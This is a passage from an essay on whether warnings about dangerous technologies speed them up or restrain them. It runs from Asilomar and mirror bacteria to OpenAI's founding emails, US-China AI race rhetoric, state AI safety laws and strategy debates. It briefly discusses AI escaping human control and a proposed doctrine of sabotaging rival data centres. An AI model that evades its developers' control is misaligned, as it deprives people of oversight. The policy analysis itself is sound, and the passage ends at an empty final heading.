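In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years a simpler method let many laboratories do this kind of work, which became known as recombinant DNA research.

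In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside. The National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules in June 1976, and began to relax them a few years later when no harm had appeared.

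People often have this example in mind when they ask scientists to regulate themselves, and it went well partly because the scientists gave up so little. The pause lasted seven months. The people who wanted it were also the leaders of the field, so it restricted their own work too. If a bacterium escaped, the first people it might infect were those handling it. The rules may also have helped the field grow by reassuring a nervous public and clarifying what laboratories could do.

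The organisers at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet government was building up Biopreparat to develop such weapons with genetic engineering. If the Americans had known, someone would surely have argued that the country could not risk a pause.

### Mirror life

The latest of these warnings concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" molecules and their DNA from "right-handed" ones, and a mirror bacterium would have both reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might get past the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because these defences largely recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, and asked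 scientists not to make them and funders not to pay for them unless there was strong evidence that they were safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

Since then, the argument has mostly been about where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules are harmless and could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make those molecules much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Some chemists object to giving up useful research to prevent an organism that may never exist.

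In July 2026, new American rules barred federal money for making mirror organisms, turning part of the request into policy within twenty months. So far nobody is known to have started a project because of the warning. But mirror cells are still too far off for anyone to have had to give up a project close to success, so this restraint will be tested only if making them begins to look easy.

### The cases side by side

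The table compares these cases with the ones in which fear led to more of a technology. Each row concerns what people might have given up, which for the physicists was publishing. The entries describe what decision-makers seem to have believed at the time, and several are debatable.

| Case | Capable rival? | Large military value? | Substitute? | Few able to do it? | Could harm those who do it? | Can others check? | Warning asks to stop? | Result |
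|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | yes | no | partly | yes | doubted | yes | yes | published |
| Fission papers, 1940 | partly | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | **withheld** |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | partly | yes | rejected |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | built |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | **given up** |
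| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | **paused, then regulated** |
| Mirror life, 2024 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | **not pursued so far** |
| Atomic bomb, 1939–42 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | built |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | no | expanded |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1971 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | expanded |
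| Al-Qaeda's anthrax, 1999 | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | attempted |
| Airborne bird flu, 2011 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | made |
| Secret software flaws | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | no | no | kept |

Perceived military value separates the outcomes best. In the seven rows where people thought they would be giving up something of great military value, nobody gave it up. Four of the other six ended in restraint.

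But that value depended on what leaders believed as well as on the technology. The American and Soviet governments made opposite decisions about germ weapons within about two years of each other. Both had nuclear weapons to fall back on, thought the other side capable, and risked accidents, and neither could check what the other was doing. But they disagreed about how much germ weapons were worth. Meselson could also gather signatures and talk to the president's adviser, which no Soviet biologist could have done. A warning may therefore work best when it persuades a government that the weapon is of little use as well as dangerous.

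Arguing that a weapon is unnecessary does not always bring restraint. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee told the government that its atomic bombs were an adequate answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the hydrogen bomb's advocates won by arguing that the Soviets might already be ahead, and that Truman's decision then made the Soviet effort more urgent. Some American officials valued the germ stockpile as a deterrent in 1969, so the government's decision to give it up does not prove that it had little value.

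The kind of warning also matters, though partly by definition. None of the six cases without a request to stop ended in restraint, while four of the seven with one did. Both requests concerning weapons of large military value failed. Of the other five, only the 1939 campaign failed, and Joliot-Curie's reasons for refusing suggest why. He did not believe in the danger, did not trust the others to keep quiet, and expected to lose by going first.

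All four cases of restraint involved a substitute and a risk to the people doing the work, but so did the Soviet germ weapons, al-Qaeda's anthrax and the bird flu experiments, where warnings did not bring restraint. These conditions probably make restraint easier without being enough to produce it.

Restraint was rare when there was a capable rival, but Nixon renounced biological weapons despite the Soviet Union. Scarce expertise seems to have made little difference, since two countries built the hydrogen bomb even though it required some of the rarest skills in the world. Being able to check what others were doing did not help much either. Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results even though he could have seen at once whether the Americans were publishing, and Nixon acted without any way to inspect Soviet laboratories.

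Checking compliance may matter more than the table suggests, because the table includes no successful agreement between rivals over a valuable weapon. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up most of their missile defences, which both had thought important, and relied on satellites to catch cheating. Sweden dropped its plans for a nuclear weapon in the 1960s, and South Africa later dismantled six finished bombs. No single warning explains any of these decisions, but they show that governments sometimes give up things of great military value. Including them would make the pattern in the table less clear.

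Seven conditions are also a lot for thirteen cases. If someone placed the six "no" entries in the military column at random, all four cases of restraint would fall among them about one time in fifty. With seven such columns, a match that good would occur by chance in roughly one table out of seven, even if nobody's judgement had influenced the entries.

Sorting outcomes into speed or restraint also leaves out a common middle result, which is rules that let the work continue. The Asilomar meeting led to such rules, as have warnings about AI in several American states.

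### How the cases were chosen

A reader objected that Belfield had picked striking cases because of how they turned out, and Belfield conceded that his essay could not prove a general pattern. He had not said what larger set of cases his two came from or how typical they were. He would like someone to study whether countries more often mistakenly sprint or mistakenly fail to sprint.

A cautionary tale does not need typical cases, but readers cannot use one to judge how likely the next warning is to backfire. Suppose that out of 100 warnings, 5 speed up a technology, 15 lead to restraint and 80 change nothing. Historians write books about all 5 that sped up a technology, because each ended in a weapon, but they cover only about 3 that led to restraint and none that changed nothing. Someone who has read all the books will think that warnings backfire five times out of eight, when they actually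 backfire one time in twenty.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, has collected cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which people declined to pursue something valuable that seemed within reach. In a 2022 essay about slowing down AI, Grace listed human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and much medical research among the things people have held back on. Her examples show that restraint is common in civilian life, where a regulator can often stop a project without a foreign rival's agreement. They also show that restraint can be a mistake. American regulators blocked trials of vaccines against a dangerous streptococcus for decades, while the disease killed hundreds of thousands of people a year.

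Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that history contains far more technological restraint than people tend to assume. Like Belfield's examples, his and Grace's were collected by people looking for one outcome, in this case restraint. Any collection of abandoned technologies will include some that were never very tempting, or that people dropped because they cost too much or did not work. Counting those as successes for caution would make warnings look more effective than they are.

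Missing records bias the sample the other way. The Manhattan Project left factories, budgets, memoirs and two destroyed cities. An official who turned down a weapon after one worried conversation may have left a page in a file, or nothing. If Berg had dropped his experiment after Pollack's telephone call, and no letter or conference had followed, hardly anyone would know about his decision. Historians mostly find restraint that came with a public argument, and they cannot tell how much quieter restraint they have missed.

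Some apparent restraint is also false. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty, so it would have counted as a country that had given up biological weapons until its programme came to light.

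## What documents show about fear and speed in AI

Sam Altman was worried about AI but decided to build it, and he explained why in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google" to build it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", run through some sort of nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied within two hours that it was "probably worth a conversation", and they announced OpenAI that December. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the exchange from the records of a later lawsuit between the two men.

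### Fear of Google

Three months earlier, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The plan he sent Musk in June, printed in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, made safety "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed that the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. So he feared both AI itself and who would control it, and the rival he had in mind was an American company, Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before.

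Musk feared the same rival. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, the same figure that Belfield later thought might tempt AI researchers into a sprint. Musk added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", much the same rule that the US Air Force's forecasters had followed in 1960.

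These messages are better evidence of motive than Szilard's tapes, because the writers explained themselves privately and at the time. But Altman was trying to recruit a rich man known to fear AI, so he had a reason to present the project as a response to danger. The lawsuit also affects which messages the public can read. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection to show that Musk had once wanted to turn the nonprofit into a business.

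Altman and Musk had also been discussing a public letter calling for regulation. In June 2015, Altman suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing it, and Musk agreed.

The email doesn't show whether AI arrived any sooner. OpenAI was still tiny in July 2017, when its co-founder Ilya Sutskever counted 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems) there and estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000. If OpenAI had closed that summer, the field would probably not have slowed much.

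OpenAI's later influence is easier to argue for. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment and competing products. Google had announced a conversational model of its own in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. OpenAI may therefore have brought forward the release of such systems, and the spending that followed, by a year or more. To put a number on it, one would have to know what Google would have done without a competitor. (Fear of AI, or of who would control it, also helped to produce later laboratories, including Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI alarmed by its pace.)

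*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an essay by henryaj, argues that people who feared AI may also have sped it up through safety research. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it to make AI safer, and it turned language models into useful assistants. Another is the discovery of scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as it grows. These made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. Scaling laws are the stronger example, since investors needed some assurance before paying for a giant model, whereas any company with a clumsy chatbot would soon have looked for ways to make it more helpful.

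### Washington looks at China

A congressional commission later repeated Altman's comparison in its official advice. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended first a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It called for long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which gives a project first call on supplies. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, after six hearings with 59 witnesses.

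The commissioners feared China, but their report of almost 800 pages mentions AGI only where it urges the United States to race for it. The recommendation contains nothing about keeping AGI under control. It also gives no estimate of China's progress, whereas officials who feared a missile gap had an estimate of Soviet missiles, although it was wrong. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the head of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report offers no evidence for this.

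The Biden administration had acted on a similar fear two years earlier, mainly by trying to slow China down. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who found that, in private, Biden's senior officials always returned to the subject of China. The administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so excitement over ChatGPT cannot explain the decision. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* notes that experts still debate whether denying China chips holds it back or speeds up its efforts to make its own.

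On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, his AI adviser, argued that the strength of R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proved Trump right. But Trump had made the decision before R1 came out. Transformer notes that the model was released the same day as the revocation, and the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous July.

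The administration's later programmes also used the language of a race. Its July 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" on its cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out. In November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order, printed in the Federal Register, that describes a "race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission itself has the more modest aim of using AI to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

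In December 2025 the same administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. Officials who believed that China was close to a decisive weapon would have been very unlikely to sell it chips that could help build one, and some of them did not believe it. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that winning meant a world that ran on American technology. These officials saw the race largely as a competition for market share. They wanted American companies to build quickly even though they feared neither AI itself nor a Chinese AGI.

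Trump's statements in late 2026 supported both competition and cooperation on AI. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim, reported that September, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The same month, Anthropic's warnings that AI might escape human control were in the news. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that people should take the warnings seriously but not use them as cover for protecting American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

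Some strategists hold both fears. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND strategy for superintelligence that aims to secure American advantage and ensure humanity's survival. A government that adopted it would have to decide which aim came first when they conflicted.

### How companies talked about the race

Race rhetoric is the public argument that a country or company must build faster or a rival will win. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, examines how technology companies used this argument in Washington. One of the four summarised the work in *Transformer*, drawing on newspaper advertisements, white papers, testimony to Congress, company submissions and the views of China specialists.

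According to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Palantir and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, also cited China when they argued for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

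China plays a smaller part in OpenAI's private messages from 2017. On 13 July, Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, discussed whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit. Eight days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". He already had other reasons, chiefly the cost of computing power. Brockman replied with a plan that ended in a "government project", with question marks for the date.

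*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI plan, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI argued that AI built on democratic principles should prevail over AI built by an authoritarian state. Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. These concerns had some basis, since the 2030 target came from the Chinese government and Chinese models were catching up. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He uses them to argue that no lead is worth sacrificing safety rules for, but a worried official could read them as proof that the threat is real.

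Competition over products is easier to document than a Chinese state race to AGI. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and that the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards it in its latest five-year plan and has not pooled the country's computing power. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors.

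American companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. Both positions may be sincere, but each suits the company's business. The race can be used to argue for either policy, so that argument probably did not lead both companies to their positions.

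*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds similar arguments in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI. It identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. One speaker cautioned against adopting China's regulations, so China served as an example of bad rules as well as a competitor. The AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, describes the same rhetoric in disputes over competition law, privacy and government support for industry.

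Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and also supported two research organisations that helped to shape Biden's policy on China. The article criticises that policy too, so it does not simply follow its funder's interests. Its main limitation is that it mostly documents what companies said and gained. Showing that their rhetoric changed a decision would require evidence that officials would have decided differently without it. Military spending on AI might have risen anyway as the technology improved.

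### Alarm in Beijing

Chinese officials have begun to express fear of AI itself. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. It warned that such an AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down.

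Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that, before the essay appeared, China's official AI safety framework had warned that AI might show a self-accelerating trend. The Straits Times reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Anthropic's warnings drew attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. If warning that AI is dangerously powerful encourages a rival to build it, one would expect to see the effect in China, but the reported response in this case was preparation for a shared danger.

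Chinese companies have not held back, however. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what *Qiushi* warned about. Public documents are also a poor guide to what a secretive government is doing. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept developing biological weapons.

### Customers, chips and ideas

Fear was far from the only reason AI advanced quickly. When OpenAI tried to hire researchers in February 2016, Brockman noted that Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000 a year and Google was paying another candidate $765,000 in cash and shares. DeepMind was also making counter-offers. So companies with products to improve were already bidding heavily for talent when OpenAI had barely started.

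Computing power mattered at least as much. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that neural networks, the earliest and simplest ideas about AI, had been "right all along" but had needed modern hardware to work. If chips were holding AI back, a frightened founder could speed it up only by getting more chips made or raising the money to buy them. People who wanted better video games had paid for much of the early development of GPUs.

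The rivalry between AI companies was often commercial. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues in an email that Google's lead in training models had made him "very, very worried". He was worried about Microsoft's products, not about danger to humanity or competition with China. The email became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google. A month after Scott wrote it, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and it eventually invested $13 billion in total.

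American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, well above the $84 billion a year that Belfield gave as his yardstick for a sprint, and they have done so without the government programme he feared. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued that the only real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

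Alarm and profit are hard to separate completely. Soon after Leopold Aschenbrenner published his 2024 essay urging the United States to beat China to AGI, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund shows how a warning can become an investment case, but its assets equal less than one percent of what the companies are spending.

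The order of events suggests that fear did more to start organisations than to fund them. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 helped produce OpenAI, which announced $1 billion in commitments from several backers at its launch. Much larger sums came after language models had improved steadily with size, and especially after ChatGPT had shown that people would use them. American spending on uranium followed a similar course. The government set up a small committee after a warning, but spent heavily only after there was evidence that a bomb would work.

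### Laws that followed the warnings

Warnings about AI have also led to laws. The first major attempt, California's SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who have warned that AI could escape human control, supported it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the veto is not good evidence that the argument about China worked.

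Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53. Two other states have followed.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
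| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |

These laws address the danger of AI itself. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which is hard to imagine in a statute without years of warnings about it. But state legislators were also responding to more ordinary concerns about powerful companies, and nobody can say how much each influenced the laws.

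Opponents nearly prevented all three laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the race with China. Despite this warning, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Later that year Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose, among other things, policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

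The state laws are a weak restraint because they make companies disclose more and let others check their work, but do not limit what companies may build. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three stronger proposals before Congress in December 2026, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three has become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

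### Reading the files too early

Documents already establish the order of some events. Altman had warned about AI before he proposed to build it, OpenAI was rethinking its nonprofit status before Musk brought up China's plan, and R1's success came too late to be the reason Trump revoked Biden's order. Documents can also show which danger people named when they asked for money or rules.

The documents are much less useful for estimating how many years fear has added or removed, because AI development is not finished and the most important files are not public. A historian reading the Manhattan Project's papers in 1943 would have found officials who sincerely feared a German bomb, but could not have checked whether Germany was building one. Nobody outside the Chinese government can yet compare its private plans with what Americans say about them. In the United States, lawsuits have made public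 many of OpenAI's early emails, but few of the papers in which Google's leaders decided how quickly to respond to ChatGPT. Those papers would help most in judging whether OpenAI made Google hurry.

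## Whether the historical comparison holds for AI

The record on AI is still incomplete, so many scholars look to nuclear history for guidance. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server, the web and the reference lists of relevant works, and found 43 works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI. Some cover the years around Hiroshima, and others cover strategy between rival powers, international institutions, or domestic safety rules.

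Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. Hatz replies that most works comparing them do not depend on the two being alike. These works use concepts such as deterrence, draw lessons from failures such as the Baruch Plan, or point out that governments once seriously discussed giving up their most powerful weapon. The differences can also be instructive, as when several researchers proposed controlling AI chips because software cannot be accounted for the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

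Hatz's selection criteria probably favour this conclusion. They excluded papers that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so people who dismiss it outright are likely to be missing. The four groups of works are also mostly about how to govern AI. Whether warnings hasten AI is a narrower question, and some differences between AI and the nuclear cases matter much more for it than others.

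### A technology with customers

Only governments wanted to buy atomic bombs, so the scientists had to persuade a president to pay for one. AI already has paying customers, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

Warnings do less to speed up AI development when companies are already spending so much on it. If fear brought another $1 billion into American AI, that would be less than a day's spending for these four companies. Fear could still speed up development by removing obstacles that money alone cannot, for example by persuading officials to drop safety rules or approve power stations faster. But commercial demand also makes warnings less able to slow development, because a pause would cost companies revenue and deprive their customers of a useful product.

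In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that an advance gets cheaper with time, until what was once impossible becomes inevitable. The Manhattan Project cost so much because its leaders pursued several methods at once to save time. Without it, he thinks, the bomb would have come several years later, and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, so he doubts that a pause would make much difference in the long run. By the same reasoning, a warning that hastened AI would make little long-run difference except to who built it first and by how much. His rule seems plausible for technologies that many people want, such as AI, but it fits less well where demand is weak or a regulator impedes development.

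Barak also notes that physicists could estimate the bomb's power with pen and paper before anyone had built one, whereas nobody can do this for future AI systems. Frisch and Peierls included such a calculation in their warning, which helped persuade governments. For AI, the most convincing evidence that powerful systems are feasible comes from the products that companies release, and investors would see those even if every critic kept quiet.

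### The Trojan horse

The first country to build the atomic bomb did not have to worry that the bomb would turn against it, but the winner of an AI race might lose control of what it had built. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace compares the situation to several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates, when each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. She argues that a city should not want the biggest horse in its own square just because other cities are pulling hard, and that people can race even when racing is not in their interest.

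Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) report in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the real risk lower. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a risk of more than ten percent.

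This difference ought to make warnings more likely to bring restraint. Suppose a government follows the simple decision rule described earlier. If it considers a rival's victory and an escaped AI equally disastrous, and the cost of building trivial by comparison, it should build only if the rival's success is more likely than its own loss of control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which China has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if the United States does not, and the United States has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it does. A government that thought this way would build, but not if it came to believe that the chance of losing control was 25 percent.

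Officials may, however, fear a Chinese victory without fearing a runaway machine. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Officials who fear only a Chinese victory will treat talk of AI's power purely as a reason to hurry.

### Counting what a rival has

American satellites eventually showed that the Soviet Union had only a few missiles. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting", and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often don't measure what they are meant to. Warnings about a rival are therefore more dangerous than they were in 1960, because a false one could go uncorrected for years. An official could also wrongly conclude that a rival was far behind.

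Chips, data centres and electricity are easier to count, but counting them can mislead. Brookings describes how Chinese companies have learned to get more from less hardware. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched the American models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. An analyst who counted chips would have underestimated V3.2, much as the CIA underestimated the Soviet bomb by relying on surveys of uranium ore. Some of the performance may also have come from "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the output of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. To the extent that they depend on it, their scores show how well they can follow American companies rather than how fast they could advance alone.

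AI is easier to assess than missiles in one respect, because anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models, whereas Americans could not test Soviet missiles. However, those tests don't cover models that a company has not released.

### The case for racing

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, argues for racing to build superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and to compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares such a lead to the one held by the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and the Iraqis lost tens of thousands. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive,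 and might even let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used.

Aschenbrenner fears what a dictatorship would do with that power. A ruler whose army and police were obedient robots would not have to worry about a coup or an uprising, so the regime might last forever. He considers a treaty unrealistic because whichever side broke it first could win within months. He also wants the lead to be long enough for safety work. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems, while a country two months ahead could not.

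He wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders woke up to AGI, and did not claim that China was already racing. He admitted that he did not know their intentions, but advised Americans to assume an all-out Chinese effort anyway. He thought China could then catch up by building power stations faster and stealing American methods. Because his argument does not depend on an estimate of China's current effort, no later count can refute it as one refuted the missile gap. This is also a weakness because, as with Groves's rule about Germany, little evidence of inaction by China would count as a reason to slow down.

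Aschenbrenner expected dramatic leaps in AI's abilities, soaring revenue and trillion-dollar computing projects to prompt China to join the race. American companies were well ahead when he wrote, so most of these developments would presumably be American. By his own account, then, an American race would help to cause the Chinese effort that he uses to justify it.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a related case in 2026. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with him that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds his claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard says Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, or why factories, energy and alliances would count for so little. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control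 AI if it did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

### Why winning might not help

Katzke and Futerman develop that last doubt into a full argument. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that a sensible rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence and try to steal the results or attack the data centres. If theft worked, the American lead would disappear, and if it didn't, war would become more likely. The United States could avoid both outcomes only if China did not understand the danger, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

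A lead in AI can be decisive only if AI improves too fast for others to catch up, and that is when controlling it would be hardest. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government, which would undermine the democracy the lead was meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same.

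Their weakest claim is that the United States would have no reason to race a rival that has not yet understood AI's importance. Aschenbrenner would answer that China will understand it sooner or later, and that the United States should build a lead before then. They may also overstate the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over an apparently harmless computing project, at least until there were clear signs that AI was rapidly improving itself.

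Katzke and Futerman are also too optimistic about inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. But the companies trying to build such systems sell earlier versions to the public, and much of the same hardware can serve both purposes. An inspector would have to judge what a data centre was computing, which is harder than finding the data centre. Their argument is strong against the claim that racing is the safe choice, but holding back would still be risky.

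### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject both a race to monopoly and a voluntary pause. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, one of the companies that had cited China when seeking military spending. They argue that a secret American project in the desert would be visible from space, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. They consider a voluntary pause hopeless because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a pause.

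They propose that each power threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to seize control through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An attacker might begin by spying, then secretly sabotage a model's training, then hack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and use missiles only as a last resort. They think the threat already exists, because large data centres are hard to defend and building one underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one. To keep the threat stable, governments would tell each other what would provoke an attack and place data centres far from cities.

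If this worked, a warning that a rival was close to superintelligence would lead a country to sabotage the rival's project instead of speeding up its own. That might slow AI down, but it would make a false warning more dangerous. Mistaken belief in a missile gap led the United States to build missiles it did not need, while mistaken belief in an AI gap could lead one nuclear power to attack another's data centres. The scheme therefore requires good estimates of a rival's progress, which are especially hard to get with AI.

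A country can also sabotage a rival's program while rushing to develop the same technology itself. The Allies repeatedly attacked the Norwegian heavy-water plant while building their own bomb as fast as they could. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want the United States to compete hard in chips and military AI, although they oppose a bid for monopoly.

### Is China sprinting?

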